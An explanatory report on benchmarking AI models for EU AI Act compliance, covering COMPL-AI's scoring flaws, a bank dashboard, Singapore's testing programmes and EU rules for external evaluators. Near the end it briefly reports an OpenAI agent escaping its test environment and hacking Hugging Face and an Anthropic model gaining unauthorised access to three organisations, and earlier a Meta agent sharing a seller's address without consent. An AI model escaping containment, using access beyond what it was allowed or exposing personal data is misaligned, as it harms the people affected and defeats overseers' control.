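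Guldimann and colleagues justify the simple average by noting that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. That doesn't mean a provider can make up for failing one requirement by doing well on the others, because a high-risk system has to meet every requirement that applies to it.

The order of averaging also matters. The paper gives a second overall score, which averages the individual requirements directly without grouping them by principle first. Under this method, GPT-4 Turbo gets 0.81 and Mistral-7B gets 0.68. Yi-34B drops from joint sixth place to joint ninth, even though the test results are the same.

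### Tests that nobody could run

If the team couldn't run a test on a model, they left that test out of the model's average. They had no training data for any of the twelve models, for example, so they left the test for biased and toxic training data out of all twelve averages. Mistral-7B's 0.99 for "privacy and data governance" is therefore based only on the copyright and email tests.

Omissions that affect only some models make the comparison less fair. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has no interpretability score, so its transparency score of 0.64 is the average of three scores: 0.91 for capabilities, 1.00 for disclosing that it is an AI and 0 for traceability. GPT-4 Turbo has a fourth score, 0.98 for interpretability, so its zero for traceability counts for a quarter of its average rather than a third. If Claude had also scored 0.98 for interpretability, its overall score would have risen from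 0.82 to 0.84, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's.

The robustness scores have a similar gap. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.90 on five tests, while Claude averaged 0.81 on two. On the two tests that both took, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.78 and 0.87 and Claude scored 0.78 and 0.85, so most of the difference comes from tests that only GPT-4 Turbo took. The paper's tables mark incomplete averages with a symbol, but a reader who sees only 0.84 and 0.82 can't tell that the two models were scored on different sets of tests. The team also copied both models' capability scores from published evaluations, which may have used different settings.

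Press coverage gave a different winner. VOA reported that Claude 3 Opus had the highest average on LatticeFlow's leaderboard, at 0.89. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave 0.89 for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. The article noted that the overall scores in LatticeFlow's reports on the models don't match those in the paper, but neither it nor VOA explained why. At least some of the individual scores match, including the 0.46 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anyone who cites an overall score from the launch should say whether it comes from the paper or the leaderboard.

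All these scores are old. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and by September 2025 the files behind LatticeFlow AI's public leaderboard, *compl-ai-board*, hadn't changed for about nine months. LatticeFlow AI later used COMPL-AI to test two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ranked them lowest on the leaderboard for cybersecurity. Both were small "distilled" models that DeepSeek had built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, so their results don't apply to DeepSeek's large R1 model.

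### No pass mark

None of the scores has a threshold for compliance. Guldimann and colleagues write that until official standards exist, they can't use the results to say firmly whether a model complies.

The paper nevertheless concludes that none of the models it examined is compliant, and that nobody could currently build a high-risk system on any of them. It bases this conclusion not on the scores but on missing documentation, because developers had published too little about their training data and methods. The criticism of their secrecy is fair, but the legal conclusion goes too far. The Act's duties for GPAI models didn't yet apply in 2024, and much of the documentation it requires is for the AI Office and companies that build on the model, not for the public. The team acknowledges that developers might be able to show more compliance by giving regulators confidential information.

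### The rebuilt version

COMPL-AI has changed a great deal since the paper. According to the project's code page in March 2026 (*COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), the suite now runs on Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The developers were still updating the benchmarks, partly because some of the old ones had become too easy for newer models, and they planned to cover the safety and security chapter of the GPAI Code of Practice.

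The page lists 27 benchmarks under nine requirements. A third of them measure capabilities, with tasks such as difficult science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. A new heading, "societal alignment", covers tests of honesty and factual accuracy. Another test of goal hijacking has replaced TensorTrust among the cyberattack tests, while LLM RuLES remains. The page also no longer includes the harmful-instructions test.

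None of the listed benchmarks covers copyright, personal data, training data or watermarks. This removes the tests on which every model got almost the same score, which is probably an improvement. But it also leaves the principle of privacy and data governance with no tests, like human oversight. An average of the remaining tests would cover less of the Act than the 2024 score did, even if those tests were better.

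The makers warn against comparing scores from the two versions, even on the same benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the first version could check which of the options A to D the model assigned the highest probability. The new version has the model write out its answer, so a model can lose the point for answering in the wrong form even if it assigns the right option the highest probability.

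Users can also choose which benchmarks to run, change their settings and limit the number of questions. The instructions begin with an example that runs five questions from one benchmark, which is useful for checking that the software works. Someone who says "we ran COMPL-AI" could therefore mean anything from five questions to the full suite, so a score in a technical file would need to be listed with the version, the settings and the number of questions.

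LatticeFlow has built a commercial service on this work. In April 2026 it launched AI Atlas, a free public registry that links legal and industry frameworks to tests on the company's own platform. In the announcement by LatticeFlow AI (2026), its chief executive says the registry maps "every requirement to an executable, technical evaluation". The announcement lists only one article of the AI Act, Article 15, which is among the easier ones to test. Even for that article, a test can measure accuracy or resistance to attack, but somebody still has to decide what level is appropriate. The company also has a commercial reason to present legal requirements as testable.

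### A bank's dashboard built on the mapping

The French bank BNP Paribas has built a tool on COMPL-AI's requirements for its own staff. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank and Dalhousie University in Canada, explains that most people who approve AI systems at the bank are not engineers, while the test software runs from a command line. In one review, someone asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. An engineer had to search a 209-line log to find the ten answers used to calculate it.

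In VERA, a reviewer picks a model, runs public benchmarks and gets a score for each of the twelve measurable requirements. Clicking a score shows the tests behind it and an example of the model's answers. The exported file identifies the exact run. For explainability and corrigibility, VERA sends the question to named human reviewers. It also records the electricity that each evaluation uses, though this can't be used to estimate the far larger amount that training may have used.

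The dashboard opens with a "Trust Factor" from 0 to 100, which combines cyber resilience (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%). A score of 70 or more is green, and one below 40 is red. Quériaux and colleagues say these thresholds are policy choices, not part of the Act.

Four small open models scored between 58.9 and 67.0 in a trial of the tool, all in the orange band. But two of the four components of the score were the same for every model. Robustness was 1.000 because the full test couldn't run on the bank's setup and a simpler check replaced it. Privacy was 0.728 because that test scans a set of 230 invented banking documents and doesn't involve the model. Together, these two components gave every model 34.6 points before its own behaviour affected the score. A model that failed every cyber-resilience test but produced no toxic text would have scored 59.6, higher than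 one of the four models tested.

VERA uses COMPL-AI's names for the requirements but sometimes tests them differently. It uses AdvBench, the collection of harmful instructions, to test cyber resilience, whereas the original COMPL-AI used it to test for harmful content. Both choices are defensible, since getting a model to follow a harmful instruction can be an attack as well as a way to produce harmful text. But the two tools' "cyber resilience" scores aren't comparable.

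Quériaux and colleagues also tested whether the dashboard helps people read results. Ten participants answered questions about one evaluation, first from the raw files and then from VERA. Their correct answers rose from 27 out of 60 to 42. The typical time per question fell from 56 seconds to 30, though with so few people that difference could be due to chance. Practice with the raw files may explain some of the improvement. Nine of the ten participants were AI researchers, not the compliance staff the bank built the tool for.

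The dashboard made people worse at one task, counting how many benchmarks had run. Seven of the ten could do this with the raw files, but only three could with VERA, which groups the benchmarks by requirement. A reviewer needs that count to notice missing tests. In an earlier internal review, someone had also mistaken a score from a substitute check for a real measurement, and VERA now labels such scores.

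The team describes the scores as technical proxies for the requirements, not legal conclusions, and as evidence that can inform a provider's risk assessment but not replace it. None of the four trial runs was used in a decision to release a model, so it is still unknown whether the dashboard improves decisions.

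## What does it mean when a regulator welcomes a tool as a "first step"?

A regulator's welcome gives a tool publicity, and perhaps the attention of the people who write the rules, but no legal standing. In the announcement of COMPL-AI's launch on 16 October 2024 (INSAIT, 2024), European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the tool "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements" and said it would help AI model providers implement the law.

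According to the Reuters story that VOA carried, the Commission was kept informed while the team developed the tool, but it can't verify external tools. The story doesn't explain whether the obstacle is legal or practical. Either way, the welcome wasn't a finding that the tests work. Regnier praised the attempt to turn the Act into technical requirements but didn't comment on any model's score or on whether the team had interpreted the Act correctly.

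Some press coverage overstated the welcome. Reuters described the tool as "supported by European Union officials". *Are AI companies complying with the EU AI Act?* (Davies) claimed in its headline that the tool could find out. (The article also attributed the score of 0.46 for discriminatory output to GPT-4 Turbo, when it belonged to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.) DeepLearning.AI's *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* was more careful, noting that LatticeFlow doesn't work for the Commission and has no legal standing to interpret the Act.

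### What the welcome changed

If a company sends the AI Office its COMPL-AI results along with a copy of Regnier's comment, the comment adds nothing to the results, because a spokesperson's remarks to journalists can't create a presumption of conformity. EU courts sometimes protect people who relied on an authority's assurances, but only if the assurances were precise and unconditional, and "a first step" is neither.

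The comment doesn't protect A from fines either. The Act caps fines for providers of GPAI models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% figure in both news stories is the ceiling for prohibited uses of AI. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made under a code of practice when it fines a GPAI provider, but it has no similar provision for scores from a tool the Commission has welcomed.

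A Commission spokesperson also told Davies that work had begun on the official route, the GPAI Code of Practice, and that providers should be able to rely on it to demonstrate compliance. This is the most useful part of the Commission's response for a company deciding what to do, but neither the Reuters story nor INSAIT's announcement included it.

COMPL-AI could still have influenced the Code. INSAIT suggested that the working groups drafting it use the team's interpretation of the Act as a starting point. The AI Office led a drafting process with many participants, according to the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026), so ideas from outside the Office could reach the drafters.

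There is no public evidence, however, that COMPL-AI shaped the Code, a harmonised standard or any enforcement decision. Some drafters may well have read the paper, but such influence is hard to trace. The only harmonised standard covers quality management and leaves little room for model tests, and enforcement is too recent for the lack of cases to mean much. There is evidence that the Code influenced COMPL-AI, whose developers later planned tests based on it.

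In its announcement, INSAIT also suggested that legislators refine the regulation to make reliable technical evaluations possible, because copyright and user privacy are hard to benchmark. This is reasonable where a duty is vague. But an official can check whether a provider has a copyright policy by asking for it, so it would be odd to rewrite the duty to have one because a benchmark can't measure it.

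### A listing in the OECD's catalogue

COMPL-AI is also listed in an online catalogue run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry describes the work as "a useful first step" towards practical recommendations for model providers. That description comes from the tool's makers, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, so it isn't a second official welcome.

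Getting a tool into the catalogue isn't hard. According to the OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, anyone can submit one, and software also imports popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Popular here means that many other users have bookmarked or copied the project. ChatGPT fills in some of the fields that describe these projects, and its work is reviewed later. The OECD removes entries that nobody has updated for two years.

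The OECD gives conflicting accounts of how much it checks submissions to its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It tells contributors that it vets submissions before publishing them, but a disclaimer elsewhere on the site describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". The catalogue's disclosures also state that the OECD doesn't independently verify what contributors submit and that a listing isn't a recommendation. Perhaps the staff check that an entry is relevant and complete but don't try out the tool. A buyer who finds COMPL-AI in the catalogue therefore learns only that it exists and how its makers describe it.

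Disclaimers like these protect the publisher, but they may not do much to caution readers who see the OECD's name at the top of the page. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) surveyed AI governance tools published by governments and international bodies, including the OECD's catalogue and Singapore's test software. They found that such tools could create a false sense of confidence unless someone evaluated the tools too, and that some used measurement methods in unsuitable contexts. Kaye and Dixon, who both belong to the OECD's network of AI experts, wanted publishers to review tools for quality and conflicts of interest.

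### The Commission's own Compliance Checker

A year after welcoming COMPL-AI, the Commission released its own tool, the Compliance Checker. It helps companies find out whether the AI Act applies to them and what steps they need to take, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). The user answers questions about a product, and the tool lists the articles that probably apply. It does not test models, though its name is easy to confuse with "LLM Checker", the name the press used for LatticeFlow's COMPL-AI when it launched.

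The law firm ZwillGen tried the checker and, in *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), praised its clear steps and links to the official text but found that users have to classify themselves. Company B, for example, would already have to know that it is the provider of its hiring tool and that the tool is an AI system rather than a GPAI model. In ZwillGen's experience, clients need the most help with these questions. The checker also apparently treats software as an AI system only if the user ticks all five parts of the legal definition, so a company that reads one part narrowly could wrongly conclude that the Act doesn't apply to it.

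The checker's answers don't bind anyone. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Calculator* page warns Czech companies that the output isn't an official position of the European Commission. Users should show it to a lawyer before acting on it. In its *Legal notice* for the site, the Commission accepts no responsibility for the information there, and it still labels the checker a beta version.

If the Commission won't vouch for the answers from its own questionnaire, a company has little reason to expect it to vouch for scores from third-party tests.

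### Singapore's toolkit and its market for testers

Singapore has launched its own tool as well as welcoming other people's. In May 2022 two public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, released AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems. Ten companies, including Google, Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS, had already tried it or given feedback. The toolkit checks what developers claim about their own systems. The Ministry of Communications and Information's launch announcement, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), explains that AI Verify doesn't define ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe.

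According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the first version of the AI Verify toolkit ran technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness on fairly simple models, such as classifiers. The foundation is an IMDA subsidiary that develops AI testing with industry. The toolkit became open source in June 2023, and a May 2025 update extended the framework to generative AI.

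AI Verify also includes process checks, which rely on documents instead of prompts to the model. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 in the current version, under eleven principles. One checks for a written policy on what to tell consumers about the system. Nine concern human agency and oversight, which COMPL-AI doesn't test. The checks therefore cover parts of company B's hiring tool that a benchmark can't, though a written policy doesn't prove that recruiters follow it.

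In February 2025 IMDA and the foundation started a pilot in which specialist firms tested other companies' AI applications. It matched 16 testing firms with 17 applications from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications were for internal use and five were for outside users.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in which companies paired up with specialists to test products the companies actually used. These teams rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check content safety in applications that served outside users. Most often they built test data for the particular use, and they usually had people or other language models judge the answers. The pilot was small and its participants were volunteers, but the findings still raise doubts about platforms that run the same benchmarks on every model.

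The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Companies and testers choose each other through commercial discussions, complete the tests within three months and submit a case study for publication. By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The applications included an AI agent for recruitment, much like company B's product, and a chatbot that gives clinical guidance to junior doctors at Changi General Hospital.

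Taking part in the sandbox has no legal effect. The AI Verify Foundation says that neither it, IMDA nor any other regulator approves applications through the programme. The programme covers only applications, not the models underneath them, so company A couldn't enter its model without an application built on it. Companies volunteer and expect publicity, so the published cases probably make AI products look better than a random sample would.

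Singapore has since moved from helping testers to accrediting them. The pilot's participants had asked for an accreditation scheme, and the government announced one in May 2026. On 14 October, the first five firms received accreditation: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive explained in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) that each firm is recognised only for particular kinds of testing.

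To qualify for accreditation from the AI Verify Foundation, a firm must show it can do the kinds of testing it offers. The foundation also examines the firm's track record, finances and operations. Accreditation is free and lasts twelve months. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation doesn't certify the systems the firm tests, and the firm's assessment doesn't cover later changes to a system. The company that buys the test remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

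This resembles the EU's accreditation of laboratories, except that the foundation may introduce accredited firms to potential customers, and one of the programme's aims is to increase the supply of testers. That aim gives the foundation some reason to be lenient about which firms it accredits. It doesn't show that the foundation has been lenient, and the one-year limit gives it regular chances to be stricter.

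Singapore's programmes also show how a voluntary document can become more influential. After the pilot, IMDA consulted on a Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* described the kit as voluntary guidelines covering four risks, including made-up answers and data leaks. The foundation now cites the kit as an example of the guidelines it checks a firm's testing against. Most companies can still choose whether to follow the kit, but a tester that wants accreditation has good reason to learn it.

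A second kit, for AI agents, came out on the same day as the first accreditations. It has testers examine each step an agent takes as well as the final result. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. A test that checked only whether the agent had arranged a visit could have counted this as a success. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which brings in expertise but also gives companies that sell AI a say in how others test it.

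Singapore is also trying to turn its experience into an international standard. In April 2026 it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers methods for testing generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). If standards bodies adopt the proposal, regulators elsewhere could refer to the standard in their own rules.

### Britain starts with the testers

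The UK government first took an approach closer to the OECD's. Its Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, a partner of the OECD catalogue, gives examples of how businesses check their AI systems. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology went further with its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap, which focuses on the people who do the checking. The department planned to bring organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, as groundwork for a recognised profession. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

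A recognised profession could help company B choose a competent tester. But the roadmap didn't legally require the company to hire one, or a regulator to accept the tester's findings.

### What the accepted tools have in common

None of these governments has published conditions for giving a tool this kind of soft approval, so the conditions below are inferred from a handful of cases.

Outsiders can usually see how the tools work. COMPL-AI and AI Verify are open source, and the sandbox publishes its case studies. The tools are voluntary, and the organisations behind them say that a result doesn't certify an AI system. Each also arrived when official methods were missing or unfinished. In October 2024, for instance, the Code of Practice was still nine months away.

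Under these conditions, a regulator risks very little by welcoming a tool. If a test turns out to be poor, the regulator can point to the disclaimer, and no product is on the market because of the test. But in all these cases, a public body welcomed the tool. Without examples of tools whose developers sought a welcome and didn't get one, we can't tell whether regulators insist on these features or whether most early tools simply have them.

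If a regulator welcomes a tool because official methods are missing, the welcome also means less as those methods arrive. Providers of GPAI models now have the Code, and outside evaluators working under it must meet criteria that Regnier didn't mention. COMPL-AI has also changed, so company A can't assume that Regnier's comment about the 2024 version applies to the tests it would run today.

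## When does the EU let an outside evaluator's results count?

Under the EU's rules for GPAI models, an outside evaluator's results have a defined role if the model's provider or the European Commission brought the evaluator in. If the provider did so under the Code of Practice, the findings become part of its own risk assessment. If the Commission did so under Article 92 of the AI Act, they can lead to corrective measures or a fine. Anyone else can publish test results, and providers or the AI Office may learn from them, but no procedure requires a decision on them.

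### Evaluators that a provider engages

The rule for providers is in Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk. Companies that have signed it must test their models and also have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test them. An evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the provider for its finances, operations or management, and the provider doesn't control its conclusions. The appendix doesn't directly bind companies that haven't signed.

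The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. The chapter lists four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks carried out with a model's help, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks enabled by it, and its large-scale manipulation of people. A company that has hired malware specialists to test its model for cyberattack risk still needs someone who understands pathogens to test it for biological risk.

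These outside tests are part of the full risk assessment, which A must complete before it releases the model. A must repeat the assessment if its reasons for considering the risk acceptable no longer hold, for instance because it has given the model new tools. For its most capable models, it must also repeat it at least every six months, with some exceptions. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

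Suppose A's evaluator wants to know whether the new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The model would probably refuse to answer through the ordinary API. Those refusals are evidence about A's safeguards, but they don't show how much the model could help someone who got around them. The evaluator may therefore need the version with the fewest safety measures, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and its internal numerical states. Under the chapter, A should give access to all of these where appropriate. A should also share information such as the system prompt and earlier test results, and provide enough computing power and engineering help. Engineering help matters because a software fault during a test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

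The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is an example, not a fixed minimum, so A could perhaps defend a shorter test that reused a familiar method.

A may not store or analyse the evaluator's prompts or the model's replies unless the evaluator expressly agrees. Without this rule, A could collect the questions and train its next model on them.

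A then sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model. The Model Report has to include any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why A chose those evaluators. It also has to describe the access they had and whether their findings influenced the decision to release. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

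They can't stop the release, however. A defines the risk levels in its own safety framework, decides how much margin to leave and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If the evaluator concludes that the model gives a novice substantial help with a virus, A may disagree and release the model anyway, but must justify that decision in detail to the AI Office.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that compliance still depends partly on the providers' own criteria. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism also applies to outside evaluation under the Code, because even if an independent evaluator measures a model very well, the provider still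 compares the result with a threshold it chose itself.

### When a provider can do without one

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It then has to treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That call and a 20-business-day test, one after the other, would take eight weeks, so the signatory has to start the search before the model is ready.

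The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose A has already taken one model, Alpha, through the whole process and found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report. A now wants to release a smaller model, Beta. It can skip the outside evaluation of Beta for cyberattacks, say, if it meets these conditions:

- A doesn't foresee any materially different way in which Beta could contribute to a cyberattack.
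- Beta scores no higher than Alpha on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of cyber ability, within a negligible margin of error.
- A knows of no other difference or reason to believe that Beta is materially riskier.

If Alpha scored 80% on general ability and 62% on cyber tasks, and Beta scores 83% and 55%, Beta fails the second condition as it stands. A could still disregard the three extra points on general ability if it can show that the increase is minor and doesn't materially increase the risk, and if it leaves a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors.

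A model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if it never went through the Code's process. The provider must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This rule probably helps companies that release less capable models more than frontier companies, whose newest models are much more capable than anything from early 2025.

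The exception is where benchmark scores have their most direct effect in the Code. A wants Beta to do well on a leaderboard, but here A avoids an outside evaluation if Beta does badly. The Code partly guards against this incentive for low scores by requiring A to run the benchmarks under the Code's rules for rigorous evaluation, which include trying to bring out everything the model can do. A could use a public benchmark for the comparison, but it couldn't just copy two scores from a leaderboard.

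After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. This includes the version with the fewest safeguards, though signatories may give fewer evaluators access to that version. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

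The European Commission's chapter also lists public leaderboards, along with user feedback, bug bounties and following social media, as examples of how a provider might monitor a model after release. A leaderboard could show A that its model is more capable than it had thought, and A might then have to reassess the risk. The leaderboard result would be a reason to do a proper evaluation but could not replace one.

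### Scoring the evaluators

The Code sets fairly general criteria for an adequately qualified evaluator. The evaluator must have significant expertise in the particular risk, be skilled and experienced in testing models, have information security procedures and agree to protect any confidential information it needs. The chapter suggests qualifications for members of a testing team, such as a relevant PhD, three years of work in the field or having designed a widely used test for the risk.

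The AI Office wants to make this more precise by scoring the evaluators. In June 2026 it invited organisations with experience of high-quality evaluations or a strong record in AI governance to apply for a workshop on the subject (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). It chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended online on 15 July.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes work toward a system, or parts of one, for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Qualification covers knowledge of the risk and skill in evaluation. Independence means freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants were positive about the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria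 for financial and management independence. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in a report published on 21 October, which gives its current views and may change as the field develops.

Financial independence is difficult to score because the provider normally pays for the evaluation. An organisation that earns 5% of its income from one provider can afford to lose that customer, while one that earns 60% may go out of business. The Code rules out financial dependence but doesn't specify where it begins. Some of the experts at the workshop came from organisations that the system could end up scoring. They had a stake in the criteria, but also the experience to spot impractical ones.

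A good score wouldn't accredit an evaluator or give its test results automatic legal effect, but it could influence whom providers hire. A provider has to explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office, and that would presumably be harder if the AI Office had given the evaluator a low score.

The AI Office also has a Network of Evaluators, in which research institutions, industry and public bodies refine methods for testing GPAI models. It grew out of a December 2024 workshop with more than 70 organisations, according to the European Commission. Participants in that workshop or another in April 2025 became members by agreeing to join, so membership is not evidence that the AI Office has examined an organisation's tests. A platform that advertised membership as a credential would be exaggerating.

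The next workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover "embedded" evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. This work has little in common with running a leaderboard that sends prompts from outside. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office asks whether embedded evaluators need public qualification tiers and who should grade them. It also asks when a provider may redact their reports, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period.

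### Experts whom the Commission appoints

The Commission doesn't have to rely on an evaluator that the model's provider selected. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so to check compliance if the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

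The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, requires the Commission to specify in its decision what access it wants and by when. The Commission can ask for access through an API, the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, as long as that access is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

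The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation, and a provider that refuses to give the required access risks a fine. An evaluator hired under the Code has the provider's commitment not to store or analyse its tests without permission, but may be unable to check that the provider keeps it.

The experts must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one whose model they test. To judge this, the Commission considers shared ownership, governance, management, staff and resources, and earlier appointments by the Commission. It also considers contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, because the regulation only tells the Commission to take it into account. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on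 the risks of advanced AI, recommended stronger criteria for independence and competence when it commented on a draft in April.

Testing the most advanced models for providers gives an evaluator experience but also counts against its independence. An organisation that tested A's model under the Code in spring will have a recent contract with a provider when the Commission looks for experts in autumn. The Commission could turn to academics with no such contracts, but they might lack the staff or equipment for a long evaluation.

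Experts have to declare their interests, keep business secrets and maintain security procedures throughout the appointment. The Commission can find them through an open call, which may also produce a list of people it can appoint later without another selection. It can also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly, or hire experts through public procurement.

The provider can't veto the choice of expert. It can send "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert doesn't meet the legal criteria, and the Commission may end the appointment if those observations prove this "manifestly and unequivocally". Showing only that the expert once criticised the provider on social media probably wouldn't be enough.

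The provider has stronger rights if the Commission moves towards a fine. It can see the documents behind the preliminary findings, except for confidential parts, and has at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of supporting evidence. The provider could include results from a public platform with its reply, and the Commission would decide how much weight to give them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine, if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds an infringement at first sight.

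### How a public leaderboard would do

A hypothetical university group runs a leaderboard that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It sends the same 500 tasks to every released model through the ordinary API, publishes the scores, and takes no money from AI companies. This is a favourable example, since many leaderboards measure nothing close to a systemic risk.

| Criterion | Evaluator under the Code | Expert under Article 92 | University leaderboard |
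|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Provider engages it | Commission appoints it | No, it tests models uninvited |
| Independence | From the provider concerned | From all AI providers | Yes |
| Expertise | In the risk and in testing models | In AI | Yes, for cyberattacks only |
| Access | May include reasoning and a version with few safeguards | Up to weights, source code and infrastructure | No, only the public API |
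| Timing | Before release, with further tests afterwards | When the Commission decides | Only after release |
| Method | Fitted to the model and the risk | Left to the Commission | Doubtful, since every model gets the same test |
| Security | Procedures in place | Procedures in place or available | Possible, but it would have to set them up |
| Confidentiality | Required if it needs secret information | Required | Possible, but it limits what the group can publish |

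The group does best on independence, though that could change. If A gave it €200,000 worth of free model use a year, the group might depend on A without receiving any payment. A company such as LatticeFlow would have to disclose whether any providers it ranks are also its customers.

The problem with the method is harder to fix, because a leaderboard has to treat all models alike to rank them fairly. The Code requires evaluators to adapt the tools, prompts and computing time to each model until they have brought out what it can do. If a model fails at 500 hacking tasks because it lacks a suitable program for running code, a leaderboard can fairly record a low score, but an evaluator under the Code should give it the program and try again. The Code also expects open-ended testing for unanticipated behaviour, which a fixed set of tasks can't provide.

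The people who built the leaderboard may still be excellent candidates to do the evaluation, since one qualification the Code suggests is having designed a widely used test for a systemic risk. If A hired them, gave them proper access and let them run a new evaluation before release, the results could count under Appendix 3.5. The Commission could also appoint them as experts. In either case, they would have to do new work, because the scores already on their website wouldn't meet the conditions.

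### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. Mätzler writes that the Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

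Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and how companies handle outside safety recommendations. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she didn't name the companies questioned but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models.

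These requests could lead to an evaluation under Article 92, because the AI Office may test a model for compliance only if the information it has obtained is insufficient. If the AI Office asks what A's evaluators could see and A answers vaguely, the Commission may have grounds to send its own experts.

The summer's security incidents made the questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, Thomas Regnier, the spokesperson who had welcomed COMPL-AI two years earlier, said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)).

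In October, Virkkunen listed "external evaluation" among the subjects of the requests to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, the Commission may have less power over the period before release, when outside evaluators are supposed to do much of their work.

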